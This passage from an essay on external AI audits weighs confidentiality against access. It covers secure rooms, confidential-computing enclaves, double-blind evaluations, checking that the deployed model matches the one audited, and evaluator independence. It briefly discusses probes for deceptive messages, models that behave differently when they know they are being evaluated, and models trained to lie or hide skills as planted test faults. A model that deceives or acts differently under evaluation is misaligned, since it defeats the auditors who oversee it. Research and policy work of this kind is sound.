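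Secrecy can also shield a developer from criticism. If an auditor has promised confidentiality, the company may treat an embarrassing result as confidential too. Commercial motives for secrecy are hard to separate from protective ones. OpenAI, for example, lists extending and maintaining its technology leadership as the first guiding principle in a document about its approach to security.

The legal definitions offer a partial test, because a trade secret must be valuable to others who could use it. A competitor would gain little from knowing that the monitoring flaw METR found at Anthropic had existed. An attacker might gain from the details until Anthropic fixed the flaw, which could justify delaying their publication but not withholding them permanently. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,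 quotes Apollo's summary, under which OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers would then have to take that conclusion on trust.

Whistleblower rules give auditors some further protection. US law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The EU directive protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. But a company can take reckless risks without breaking any law, and the US immunity wouldn't cover an auditor who published the company's secrets to warn the public.

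### Auditors who work for several developers

Suppose an auditor examines two competing developers and learns that the first abandoned a training method after six months of work. She then asks engineers at the second why they still expect that method to work. She has shared no documents and named no company, but her question may save them months. If the second developer later adopts an approach like the first one's, it may also struggle to prove that its engineers thought of it independently.

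OpenAI already guards against this with other contractors. Its *Professional Services Security Measures* forbids a subcontractor's assigned staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time, unless OpenAI approves in writing. A similar rule would be awkward for auditors who work with several labs. METR, for example, has worked with Anthropic and is due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. According to Mowshowitz, it will have access to checkpoints and records of what the model did in training, both of which a competitor would want to see.

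A developer may also buy an auditor. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is another of the four assessors in OpenAI's pilot. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. If one developer bought a firm that had audited the others, it would gain employees who remember what they saw. Confidentiality agreements would still bind them, but the other developers would struggle to detect a breach.

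Even so, banning auditors from serving competitors would probably do more harm than good. Few organisations can do this work, and an auditor with only one possible client would depend on that client's goodwill. She also could not notice that one company's monitoring is much weaker than another's. Engineers who move between AI companies carry far more detailed knowledge than most auditors acquire, and the industry tolerates it. Accounting firms audit competitors by using separate teams and restricting what those teams share. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors rely on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which reduce the risk without limiting an auditor to one client.

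### Google's case for testing outputs

All these risks would be easier to avoid if auditors could learn what they need from a system's outputs. Google claimed in 2021 that reading source code is never the best way to verify an AI system's performance. Casper and colleagues reject this claim, but it is more plausible than it may first appear. A language model's source code describes how to train and run it, but most of what the model has learned is in the weights. An engineer could read every line of the code without finding out whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent. She would learn more by asking it a thousand times in different ways. NTIA also accepts that inputs and outputs may be enough to show a researcher whether an application has produced discriminatory outcomes.

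But the claim is only about source code, so it gives no reason to withhold activations or fine-tuning access, which auditors want because the code reveals so little about what the model has learned. The claim is also only about performance, and an auditor may need to check other things. For example, someone reading the relevant code and configuration might have seen the faulty setting in Anthropic's internal monitoring, which no set of prompts to a public chatbot would have uncovered.

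The EU's lawmakers adopted part of Google's reasoning. The AI Act, as they passed it in 2024, lets a market surveillance authority obtain the source code of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to check whether the system complies with the law. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

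## The case that auditors can look inside without holding a copy

An auditor who uses a probe to look for users' politics in a chatbot's activations needs a computer that holds the weights, but it doesn't have to be her own. A model with 744 billion two-byte weights takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Recording 8,000 two-byte activations for each of 2,000 conversations produces about 32 megabytes. For her report, she needs only the AUROC, which is a single number.

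People who hold the third position argue that a developer can therefore let the auditor choose the analysis, run it where the weights already are, and release only the results. On this view, the choice between a deep audit and a secure model is partly false. It is only partly false because someone still has to decide which analyses may run and which results may leave, and each side has to trust somebody to carry out those decisions. There are three main arrangements:

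| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the auditor sends in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | The developer, on its own servers | A question and the code to answer it | Results of the code that the developer approved |
| Secure room | The developer, on its own premises | Her tests, her tools and herself | Notes and results that staff have checked, plus whatever she remembers |
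| Confidential computing | A protected area of a chip, which receives an encrypted copy | Encrypted tests and code | Results that both sides agreed to release, with a signed record of what ran |

### Research interfaces and mock models

Outside researchers have already used a research interface to study a commercial AI system, though it was not a language model. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 project at Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion uploaded data about its videos to a secure server running software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The data included how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. Dailymotion also gave the researchers mock data for developing their code.

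The researchers asked whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured suggestive videos, and they sent their code with an explanation of how it would answer the question. Dailymotion's staff reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data. The researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, but they never saw the data. According to Beers and Toner, this arrangement also spared both sides an extensive legal review.

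An auditor of a language model can practise on a mock model, which accepts the same commands as the real one but contains different weights. If her code for reading activations crashes, she can fix it before running it on the real model. But she can't learn from the mock what she will find in the real model, or whether she has chosen the right layer to examine. She will often have to revise her analysis after the first real result, and the developer will have to approve the new version. A realistic mock may also reveal design information, such as the number of layers.

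These approvals take time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports timings from a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI. Even with everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running one test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so the people approving the test had no secrets to protect. At the same pace, writing 100 successive tests and getting them approved would take an auditor about 45 hours. That would be tolerable for a fixed set of tests, but less so for interpretability research, which depends on following one odd result to the next.

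A research interface requires much more trust from the auditor than from the developer. Dailymotion could read the researchers' code and refuse to run it, while the researchers had to trust that the company had uploaded complete data. An auditor of a language model also has to trust that her code ran on the model customers use. Beers and Toner suggest that later versions could guard against a company that deletes logs or substitutes a different model.

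Beers and Toner also point out that, in every deployment up to then, the company could refuse any question. A developer could therefore offer a technically excellent interface and still refuse an analysis that might embarrass it. They want legislation as a backstop. Their example is a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. A similar law for AI audits could remove the developer's veto while leaving the weights on its servers.

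### Secure rooms and clean teams

Courts face a related problem in patent cases, where one company's experts may have to read a competitor's source code. Under a model order from the federal court for Northern California, the owner puts the code on a computer without internet access in a secured room. The other side's experts can search the code there and request limited portions on paper, but they may not copy it to any device. People who see the most sensitive technical material also may not work on patent applications in the same field for two years after the case ends.

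An AI developer can do much the same with a model. Its staff load the weights onto computers on the company's premises and check the auditor's tools before she brings them in. She runs her analyses, which may include fine-tuning, and the staff check her notes and results before she takes them out. OpenAI plans a secure on-site environment of this kind as part of its programme for embedded assessors. The auditor can follow up an unexpected result without waiting for approval of a new proposal. She can also read confidential documents and interview engineers in the same building, which she couldn't do through an interface that only runs code.

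Even when auditors don't hold a copy of the model, someone has to negotiate the terms of access and pay for any secure facility. Beers and Toner describe existing arrangements as hard to scale because they typically need lengthy legal agreements, a secure facility or tight limits on the questions researchers may ask. These requirements are manageable for a few auditors at a few developers, but they would be a serious obstacle for a university group that wanted to compare ten models.

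Even if an auditor works in a locked room that the weights can't leave, the auditor may remember a training method. Companies that plan to merge often limit this kind of leak by appointing a clean team, because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other before a merger is complete. The team, which usually includes outside lawyers and consultants, studies both companies' confidential figures and passes on only totals or conclusions. An auditing firm could similarly have one team read a developer's training records and pass only its findings to colleagues who work with other developers. Those colleagues then couldn't reveal an abandoned training method by asking a careless question. But they also couldn't check the evidence themselves, and the firm would need more staff.

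Casper and colleagues discuss legal and physical safeguards like these as well as technical ones. Financial auditing shows how strong legal duties can be. Financial auditors routinely see salaries, unannounced deals and other information that competitors would want. The international code of ethics for accountants includes confidentiality among its five fundamental principles, and an accountant who breaches it can lose the right to practise. AI auditing has no established profession with comparable penalties, so developers rely mostly on contracts.

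Contracts and professional duties protect trade secrets better than they protect weights. An auditor who values her career has a strong reason not to repeat what an engineer told her, but her discretion won't stop someone from stealing the weights from her laptop. Developers can reasonably insist that the weights stay in a secure environment and accept a professional promise of confidentiality for much of the rest.

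In a secure room, the auditor has to trust the developer to load the right model. She also has to trust the developer not to study her tests, since everything she types runs on the developer's computers.

### Why auditors need secrets too

A developer that knows the test questions can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of about half of the 31 models examined. They also cite findings that such leaks inflate scores, and do so more when the model is larger or more data has leaked.

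The tests themselves can also be sensitive. A government that wants to know whether a model can help with biological weapons may not want to send a company its most worrying questions. Beers and Toner argue that keeping audit prompts confidential could also make private auditing more viable as a business, because auditors could treat the prompts as intellectual property.

Many auditors have relied on developers' promises not to log their prompts, but an auditor can't easily tell whether a copy has ended up in later training data. She could avoid this problem by running the tests on her own computers, but then the developer would have to give her the weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that one side has always had to take the risk.

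A neutral host could hold both the model and the tests. *TRUCE* (2024) includes this among several designs for private testing, with the evaluation running on unencrypted data. The developer then has to trust the host to protect the weights, and the auditor has to trust it to keep the tests away from anyone training the model. The host would also become an attractive target, especially if it served several developers. *TRUCE* also describes a design in which the owners encrypt the model and the tests so that they can be decrypted only inside a protected area that the computer's operator can't read.

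### One audit inside a protected chip

The second option is confidential computing. The chip sets aside a protected area, often called an enclave, and encrypts its memory with a key that the computer's operator never has. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the core of the operating system can't read an enclave's memory. The enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed record of the software it is running.

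The chip can produce this signature because the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the matching public keys. The chip signs hashes of the software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one character, and recovering the file from its hash is practically impossible.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how to use these parts in an audit:

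1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and test data.
2. An enclave starts from a publicly known software image and creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the enclave, but only the enclave has the private key to decrypt it. The chip signs a record that contains the public key and the hashes of the software.
3. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes match the software it expects. If they do, it encrypts the weights and sends them in.
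4. The auditor makes the same checks and sends in her encrypted code and data.
5. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test inside a sandbox, which stops the test code or the model from tampering with the rest of the system. The test produces one overall score.
6. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

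If M is the model, T the test code and data, and R the score, the published statement contains H(M), H(T) and R, where H is the hash function. Readers can verify that this test gave this score on this model without seeing M or T. Later, a customer can use the model through another enclave, which hashes the weights it receives and stops if the result doesn't match H(M). The developer keeps its own copy, the auditor never gets one, and the company that owns the computer sees only encrypted data.

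Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without a GPU. They used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and compressed its weights to four bits each to save memory. With 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, they got these results:

| | Enclave, compressed model | GPU without enclave, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
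| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The prototype was slow and expensive, but much of the cost came from processors poorly suited to language models. The same compressed model cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens on similar processors without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a production version on GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times. The difference in accuracy is a bigger problem for an auditor, because she would have signed proof of a score for a model that behaves slightly differently from the original. The protocol lets an enclave certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two would fail on the same prompts.

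In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that can also encrypt the traffic between GPUs, and NVIDIA now supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They could repeat the audit on chips from different manufacturers, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the score more trustworthy and the secrets less safe. Suppose that each of three kinds of chip has an independent 1% chance of being broken. A false score would get past someone who checked all three only if every chip were broken, a one-in-a-million chance. But the weights would be on all three chips, so the chance of a leak from at least one would be about 3%. A developer worried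 about theft should prefer one well-tested chip, while a public that distrusts the developer might prefer three.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI considers enclaves a significant extra layer of defence, but not sufficient on their own to secure an entire system. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) cites the technology's known vulnerabilities and lack of security certifications.

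### Getting activations out of the enclave

The *Attestable Audits* prototype kept the weights secret, but its test code reported only a score based on the model's answers. According to Anthropic's paper, debugging tools don't work inside an enclave, because anyone who could pause and inspect the program could also read its secrets. An auditor who wants activations therefore can't attach her own tools from outside, and they have to be part of the software that both sides approve before the enclave receives any secrets.

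*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a standard set of such instruments. They would give the auditor information about the model's internal computations without showing her the raw weights. A second component would control what leaves the system and limit how much of the model anyone could extract. In the political example, the enclave could train the probe, keep the activations inside and release only the AUROC. The proposal offers three layouts that divide trust differently between the parties, so a developer who rejects one might accept another. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but engineers still have to build and test the evaluation layer.

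A 2026 pilot suggests that at least part of this layer is practical. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, designed a system in which auditors could record and alter activations, compute gradients with respect to the model's input, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handled each token. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that Pour Demain tried AISI's open-source interpretability tool, vllm-lens, in enclaves on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters that ran on eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves and sells them, so they had an interest in a good result.

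They report that confidential computing made the model 33–38% slower with the tool attached, compared with 5–7% in ordinary use. Confidential computing encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU, which adds a small delay to each instruction the processor sends. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence of instructions for a token once and replays it with a single instruction. The tool has to copy out activations between steps, so it can't use the recording, and the processor has to send hundreds of instructions for each token, each with its own delay.

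These percentages leave out the time the tool adds even without protection. In one set of timings, an unprotected run took 0.445 seconds without the tool and 1.567 seconds with it, while a protected run with the tool took 2.168 seconds. Looking inside securely therefore took nearly five times as long as an ordinary run. That would be far too slow for a service with millions of customers, but it is probably acceptable for an audit with a few thousand prompts. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could recover some of the lost speed by slowing down only the layers under study.

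The pilot tested whether the system works technically. McCann-Sayles and Verma name no developer that took part, so the pilot can't show that a company would trust the system with secret weights. The methods they list also don't include fine-tuning. An enclave could in principle fine-tune a model and release only the test results, but this would need more instruments and more rules about what may leave the enclave.

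### A test that neither side could see

Google has placed secret model weights in an enclave for an outside test. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a small Gemini model in which the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. The questions covered hazards such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts.

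Both sides may also want to hide their code, which makes approval harder. A developer's code for running the model can reveal its architecture, and an auditor's code can reveal her method. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts, provided those parts use only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two arrays of numbers, for example, can't send anything over a network. If a program confirms that the hidden code uses only functions like this, the other side knows without reading the code that it can't send data out.

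Google couldn't fully meet that standard in the pilot. Some of its code relied on the company's own functions, which would have taken too much engineering work to rewrite, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect everything. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code to check that the hashes matched, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. As Trask and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence that Google couldn't see the prompts therefore depended partly on Google. The pilot better supports the claim that a developer can protect its weights this way, since Google ran the model on its own cloud and was satisfied with the protection.

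The evaluators received the model's replies but no activations, so the pilot gave them only black-box access despite its cryptography. Pour Demain's pilot offered a view of the internals but had no named developer with secrets at stake. The third position needs both internal access and a developer with secrets at stake, and neither pilot combined them. Google's model was also small enough to run on a single GPU, while the largest models would need protected clusters. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, not computing power.

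Complete secrecy can also make an audit less useful to the developer. If AVERI found a dangerous reply, Google couldn't look up the prompt that caused it. AVERI could share some of these prompts to help Google fix the fault, but AVERI would then need new prompts to check that the fix worked on more than those examples.

Developers have their own reasons to pay for this technology. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), OpenAI has called for trusted computing on AI chips, Anthropic has published a joint paper on running models confidentially, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. If developers build these systems to protect their weights from theft, giving auditors secure access will cost much less than building a system for audits alone.

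### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Even a flawless audit reveals little about a product if the developer later deploys a different model. Anthropic has worked on a technique, which it first called provable inference, that could help auditors detect such a switch. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes the technique's original goal as signing a model's outputs so that they could be traced to a specific set of weights.

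In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported a working prototype that runs on the company's live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic and found one extremely rare, harmless fault. The company now calls the project inference verification, because several methods can provide the same assurance. It presents the work as a security measure and doesn't mention any use by outside auditors.

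One such check compares activations. With *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, the server stores a compact fingerprint of the activations it computed while producing a reply. A checker who has the weights recomputes the activations and sees whether they match. The comparison allows for the tiny numerical differences between types of GPU but detects the larger ones caused by a different model. In tests, the method caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. It needed only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Cryptographic proofs could let the checker work without the weights, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower.

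For a closed model, either the developer or a program inside an enclave would have to do the checking. An auditor who relied on the developer's check would be trusting the company whose honesty she wanted to verify. With an enclave, she could confirm for herself that the checking program was genuine and held the weights she had tested. A match still wouldn't cover any separate filters around the model, which the developer can change without changing the weights.

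## The case that access is not what audits lack most

Suppose developers and auditors solve all of these technical problems. An auditor can run any analysis on the right model, read the training records and question the engineers. She finds and reports that the company's monitoring misses a dangerous kind of behaviour. The company releases the model on schedule without changing anything.

Sceptics don't defend developers who keep auditors out, but they worry less about a lack of access than about auditors seeing everything and still constraining nobody. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* summarises an essay by Gabriel Alfour as arguing that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them.

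Casper, who argued for white-box access in 2024, has since helped produce some of the best evidence for this view. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which he wrote with three co-authors, examines how companies and governments responded to evaluations that outsiders published between March 2023 and August 2026. It draws on 449 reports containing 1,120 findings. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings that the study could track, and only one case involved binding action.

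Companies may have fixed some faults quietly or without crediting the auditor. The study would count those fixes as no response, so companies probably ignored fewer than 86% of the findings. The totals also combine all the reports, which means they don't show whether companies respond more often to deeper audits.

### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) takes its title from the sceptics' objection. The article starts from AI companies' promises to let outside evaluators into their operations and discusses how to make the results useful. Access gives auditors something to measure, but they also need a method that is relevant to the question, and they have to report enough for others to judge their answer.

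*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) treats safety evaluations as experiments and recommends asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support. In Batalis's example, biologists claim that a treatment suppresses production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. But the treated cells might make just as much of the protein and break it down faster.

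An auditor with white-box access can make a similar mistake. Suppose she trains a probe to detect deceptive messages. In her test, it catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, so the company calls it a reliable monitor. The deployed model then sends 10 million messages, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches about 95 of those but also flags about 100,000 honest messages. Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, and the company is unlikely to check every flag.

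*Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, offers three questions that would expose the mistake: what someone claims about the system, what the test covered, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Here the test showed that the probe could separate honest messages from deceptive ones, but the company's claim also depended on how rare deception is in real use.

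Readers can check such a claim only if the auditor publishes enough detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says reports should help readers interpret the results, decide about deployment, judge the evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. If the auditor published only her probe's AUROC, readers couldn't work out how many false alarms to expect.

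Even careful auditors with deep access may struggle to interpret what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Methods for evaluating AI agents are also unsettled. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026), Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues conclude that many existing practices are ill-suited to systems that act autonomously over time.

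### An evaluator that the company can remove

Even with better methods, auditors may not be free to report what they find. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the field's independence as well as its science.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. He cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges argues that bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't opt out of their oversight, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

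Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules for accountants. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR from the start, but admits having no proof.

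These ties, and the subtler pressure of hoping to be invited back, give METR a reason to be lenient, but they don't show that it has been. The AI Evaluator Forum would forbid AI companies to own or govern embedded evaluators, or to reward them for particular findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines the forum's longer standard for independence and finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access. Even if the company never threatens her, an evaluator may know that a harsh report could be her last.

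Gyges also objects to METR's size, since it has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Headcount alone is a poor measure, because auditors can work from samples. If one in 1,000 of a company's logs contains a violation, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one violation, however many logs there are. At five minutes a log, one person could read the sample in about six weeks. But if only one log in a million contains a violation, the auditor needs a sample of 3 million for the same chance, which would take one person about 125 years to read. She would have to leave most of the reading to AI systems, perhaps including the developer's own.

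### What a model's replies can prove

An auditor who wants only black-box access to a public chatbot can usually buy an account. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because only this access yields evidence they can attribute to the system with certainty.

A New York City law requires annual independent bias audits of software that ranks job applicants. If an auditor submits matched applications from men and women and the software ranks the women lower, she has direct evidence of how it treats women. If she finds that its training data included few women, she has grounds for suspicion, but the developer may have corrected the bias later. Balanced training data wouldn't show that the software is unbiased either.

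Black-box tests have practical advantages too. Auditors can run the same test on different systems, keep using it when a developer changes training methods, and repeat it cheaply. A test of the public service also covers its filters, and the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer to load the right model.

Cen and Alur acknowledge that a model's replies can't show what its developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice, and may not be enough for a court to hold someone accountable. They suggest filling some of these gaps with grey-box access, such as output probabilities, and with other information, such as related open models. Output probabilities could show, for example, that the model only narrowly refused a request. Records of how the developer built the system are better evidence of the developer's conduct, but they don't show how the finished system behaves.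 Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because nobody can tailor a large-scale auditing procedure to every system.

Apollo Research (2026) warns about evaluation awareness. This doesn't undermine Cen and Alur's point about attribution, because the replies still come from the system, but those replies may be a poor guide to what customers will see.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much further access it needs. The law sets a starting presumption, and one side must produce enough evidence to overturn it. Suppose a rule allows harmful replies to at most 1% of a certain kind of request, and an auditor sends 1,000 randomly chosen requests of that kind. Suppose also that the law allows a 5% risk of wrongly overturning the presumption for a model exactly at the limit.

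| Starting presumption | Harmful replies needed to overturn it |
|---|---|
| The model complies | 16 or more |
| The model breaks the rule | 4 or fewer |

A model that gives ten harmful replies would pass under the first presumption and fail under the second. Deeper access doesn't help lawmakers choose between the presumptions, but a larger sample makes the choice matter less. With 100,000 requests, the two thresholds would be about 1.05% and 0.95%, so the choice would affect only models very close to the limit. The auditor needs only black-box access to test a larger sample, but she would need other evidence to claim that the model never gives a harmful reply.

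### A few insiders or many outsiders

Limiting exposure favours giving deep access to a few trusted auditors, because each additional person who can reach the weights or training records adds some risk. Another researcher with an ordinary account adds very little. Developers are also likely to prefer auditors they already know. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluators without existing ties to companies had limited access. But other people can trust an auditor less because she is familiar to the developer.

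Many outsiders with shallow access can be more likely to find some faults than one insider with deep access. Suppose a fault appears only in an unusual kind of conversation, and each of 100 outside researchers has a 3% chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will notice it about 95% of the time. One insider with much better tools might have a 60% chance. But if the fault is in the company's internal monitoring, the insider may be the only one who can find it.

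Outsiders can also repeat one another's tests, so readers don't have to trust any single researcher. Readers often can't check an insider's report because the evidence is confidential. Outsiders still depend on the company to some extent. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that AI companies can restrict researchers' accounts and that many block certain requests.

Opening a public chatbot to more researchers and admitting six trusted evaluators for an internal audit are not substitutes for each other. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone isn't enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to admit several organisations with different views and let them report where they disagree. This would give internal audits some of the variety of outside scrutiny,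 but it would also increase exposure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding, since companies now choose their own assessors.

### Why revocable access may still be worth having

Defenders of deep access reply that an independent auditor who sees very little will have little to report. METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report partly supports this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also had extensive confidential data. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its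 models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

The two reviews covered different risks, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of access. In the second, though, METR published an awkward judgement about a company that could end its access. In a discussion of Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, one reader recommends judging evaluators by decisions like this rather than by their associations. The reader argues that expertise is rare and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, but takes evaluators' fear of losing access more seriously. METR's review is only weak evidence on that point, because it didn't threaten a major release.

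Charnock and colleagues partly support both sides. They find that outside evaluators often lack access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. A developer could grant access but give an auditor only a week to use it.

Supporters of embedded evaluation also hope voluntary access will prepare the way for binding powers. In their later paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend, as a starting point, that developers begin now with at least quarterly reports and clear ways to escalate serious findings. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's pilot weaker than its chief executive's pledge but hopes it will serve as a bridge. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Lawmakers could write better requirements if auditors had already learned which records matter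 and how long the work takes.

A voluntary scheme could also make legislation seem unnecessary. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the companies that build and sell AI also help design its evaluations, which double as marketing. METR has had to correct people who thought it was providing oversight. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude.

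### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers can measure how much more auditors find with deeper access, as Goyal, Cen and Ho have begun to do. Embedded evaluators could count the faults that companies fix without announcing it, which would improve on the Belfer Center's figures. Researchers could also test whether evaluators soften their reports for fear of losing access, by giving some of them fixed contracts that the developer can't end early and others contracts that it can choose not to renew. If both groups examined the same systems, consistently milder reports from the second group would support Gyges and Bak-Coleman.

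Other disputes are about which institutions people trust. Two people could agree about what ties METR has to Anthropic and still disagree about whether a well-informed evaluator with friends at the company is better than a stranger who knows less. They could also disagree about whether a developer should have to prove that its model is safe. Critics also disagree about whom evaluators should be independent of. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. An evaluator could cut every link to AI companies and still not satisfy those critics. A government inspector whom companies couldn't dismiss would answer Gyges's complaint about revocable access, but would give people who distrust the government a new reason to doubt the findings.

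## How much more auditors find when they can see inside the model

In a real audit, nobody knows all the faults in the model. If an auditor with white-box access reports five, nobody can tell whether she missed fifty more, or whether someone with an ordinary account would have found the same five. Researchers therefore plant a fault themselves by training a model to lie or to hide a skill. They then give auditors different kinds of access and count how often they find it.

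In these experiments, how much auditors gain from seeing inside the model depends on what they are trying to find out. Activations help a lot in detecting a familiar kind of lie, but hardly at all in measuring unequal treatment. In the largest comparison of tools for finding unknown bad behaviors, the best tools didn't use activations.

### Three audits with adjustable access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's access, data and computing power. The auditor was a small neural network, trained on labelled examples to answer the audit question using what each level of access revealed about the audited model. At the lowest level, it received only the model's output. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind that output, then the model's hidden layers, from the one nearest the output back towards the input.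 The researchers measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the size of the auditor network.

Training networks for every combination of auditor resources, such as queries and activations, showed which combinations gave the same score, and therefore how much of one resource can make up for less of another. If an auditor with many queries and no activations does as well as one with few queries and some activations, a developer that won't release activations can offer more queries instead.

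| | Unequal treatment | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
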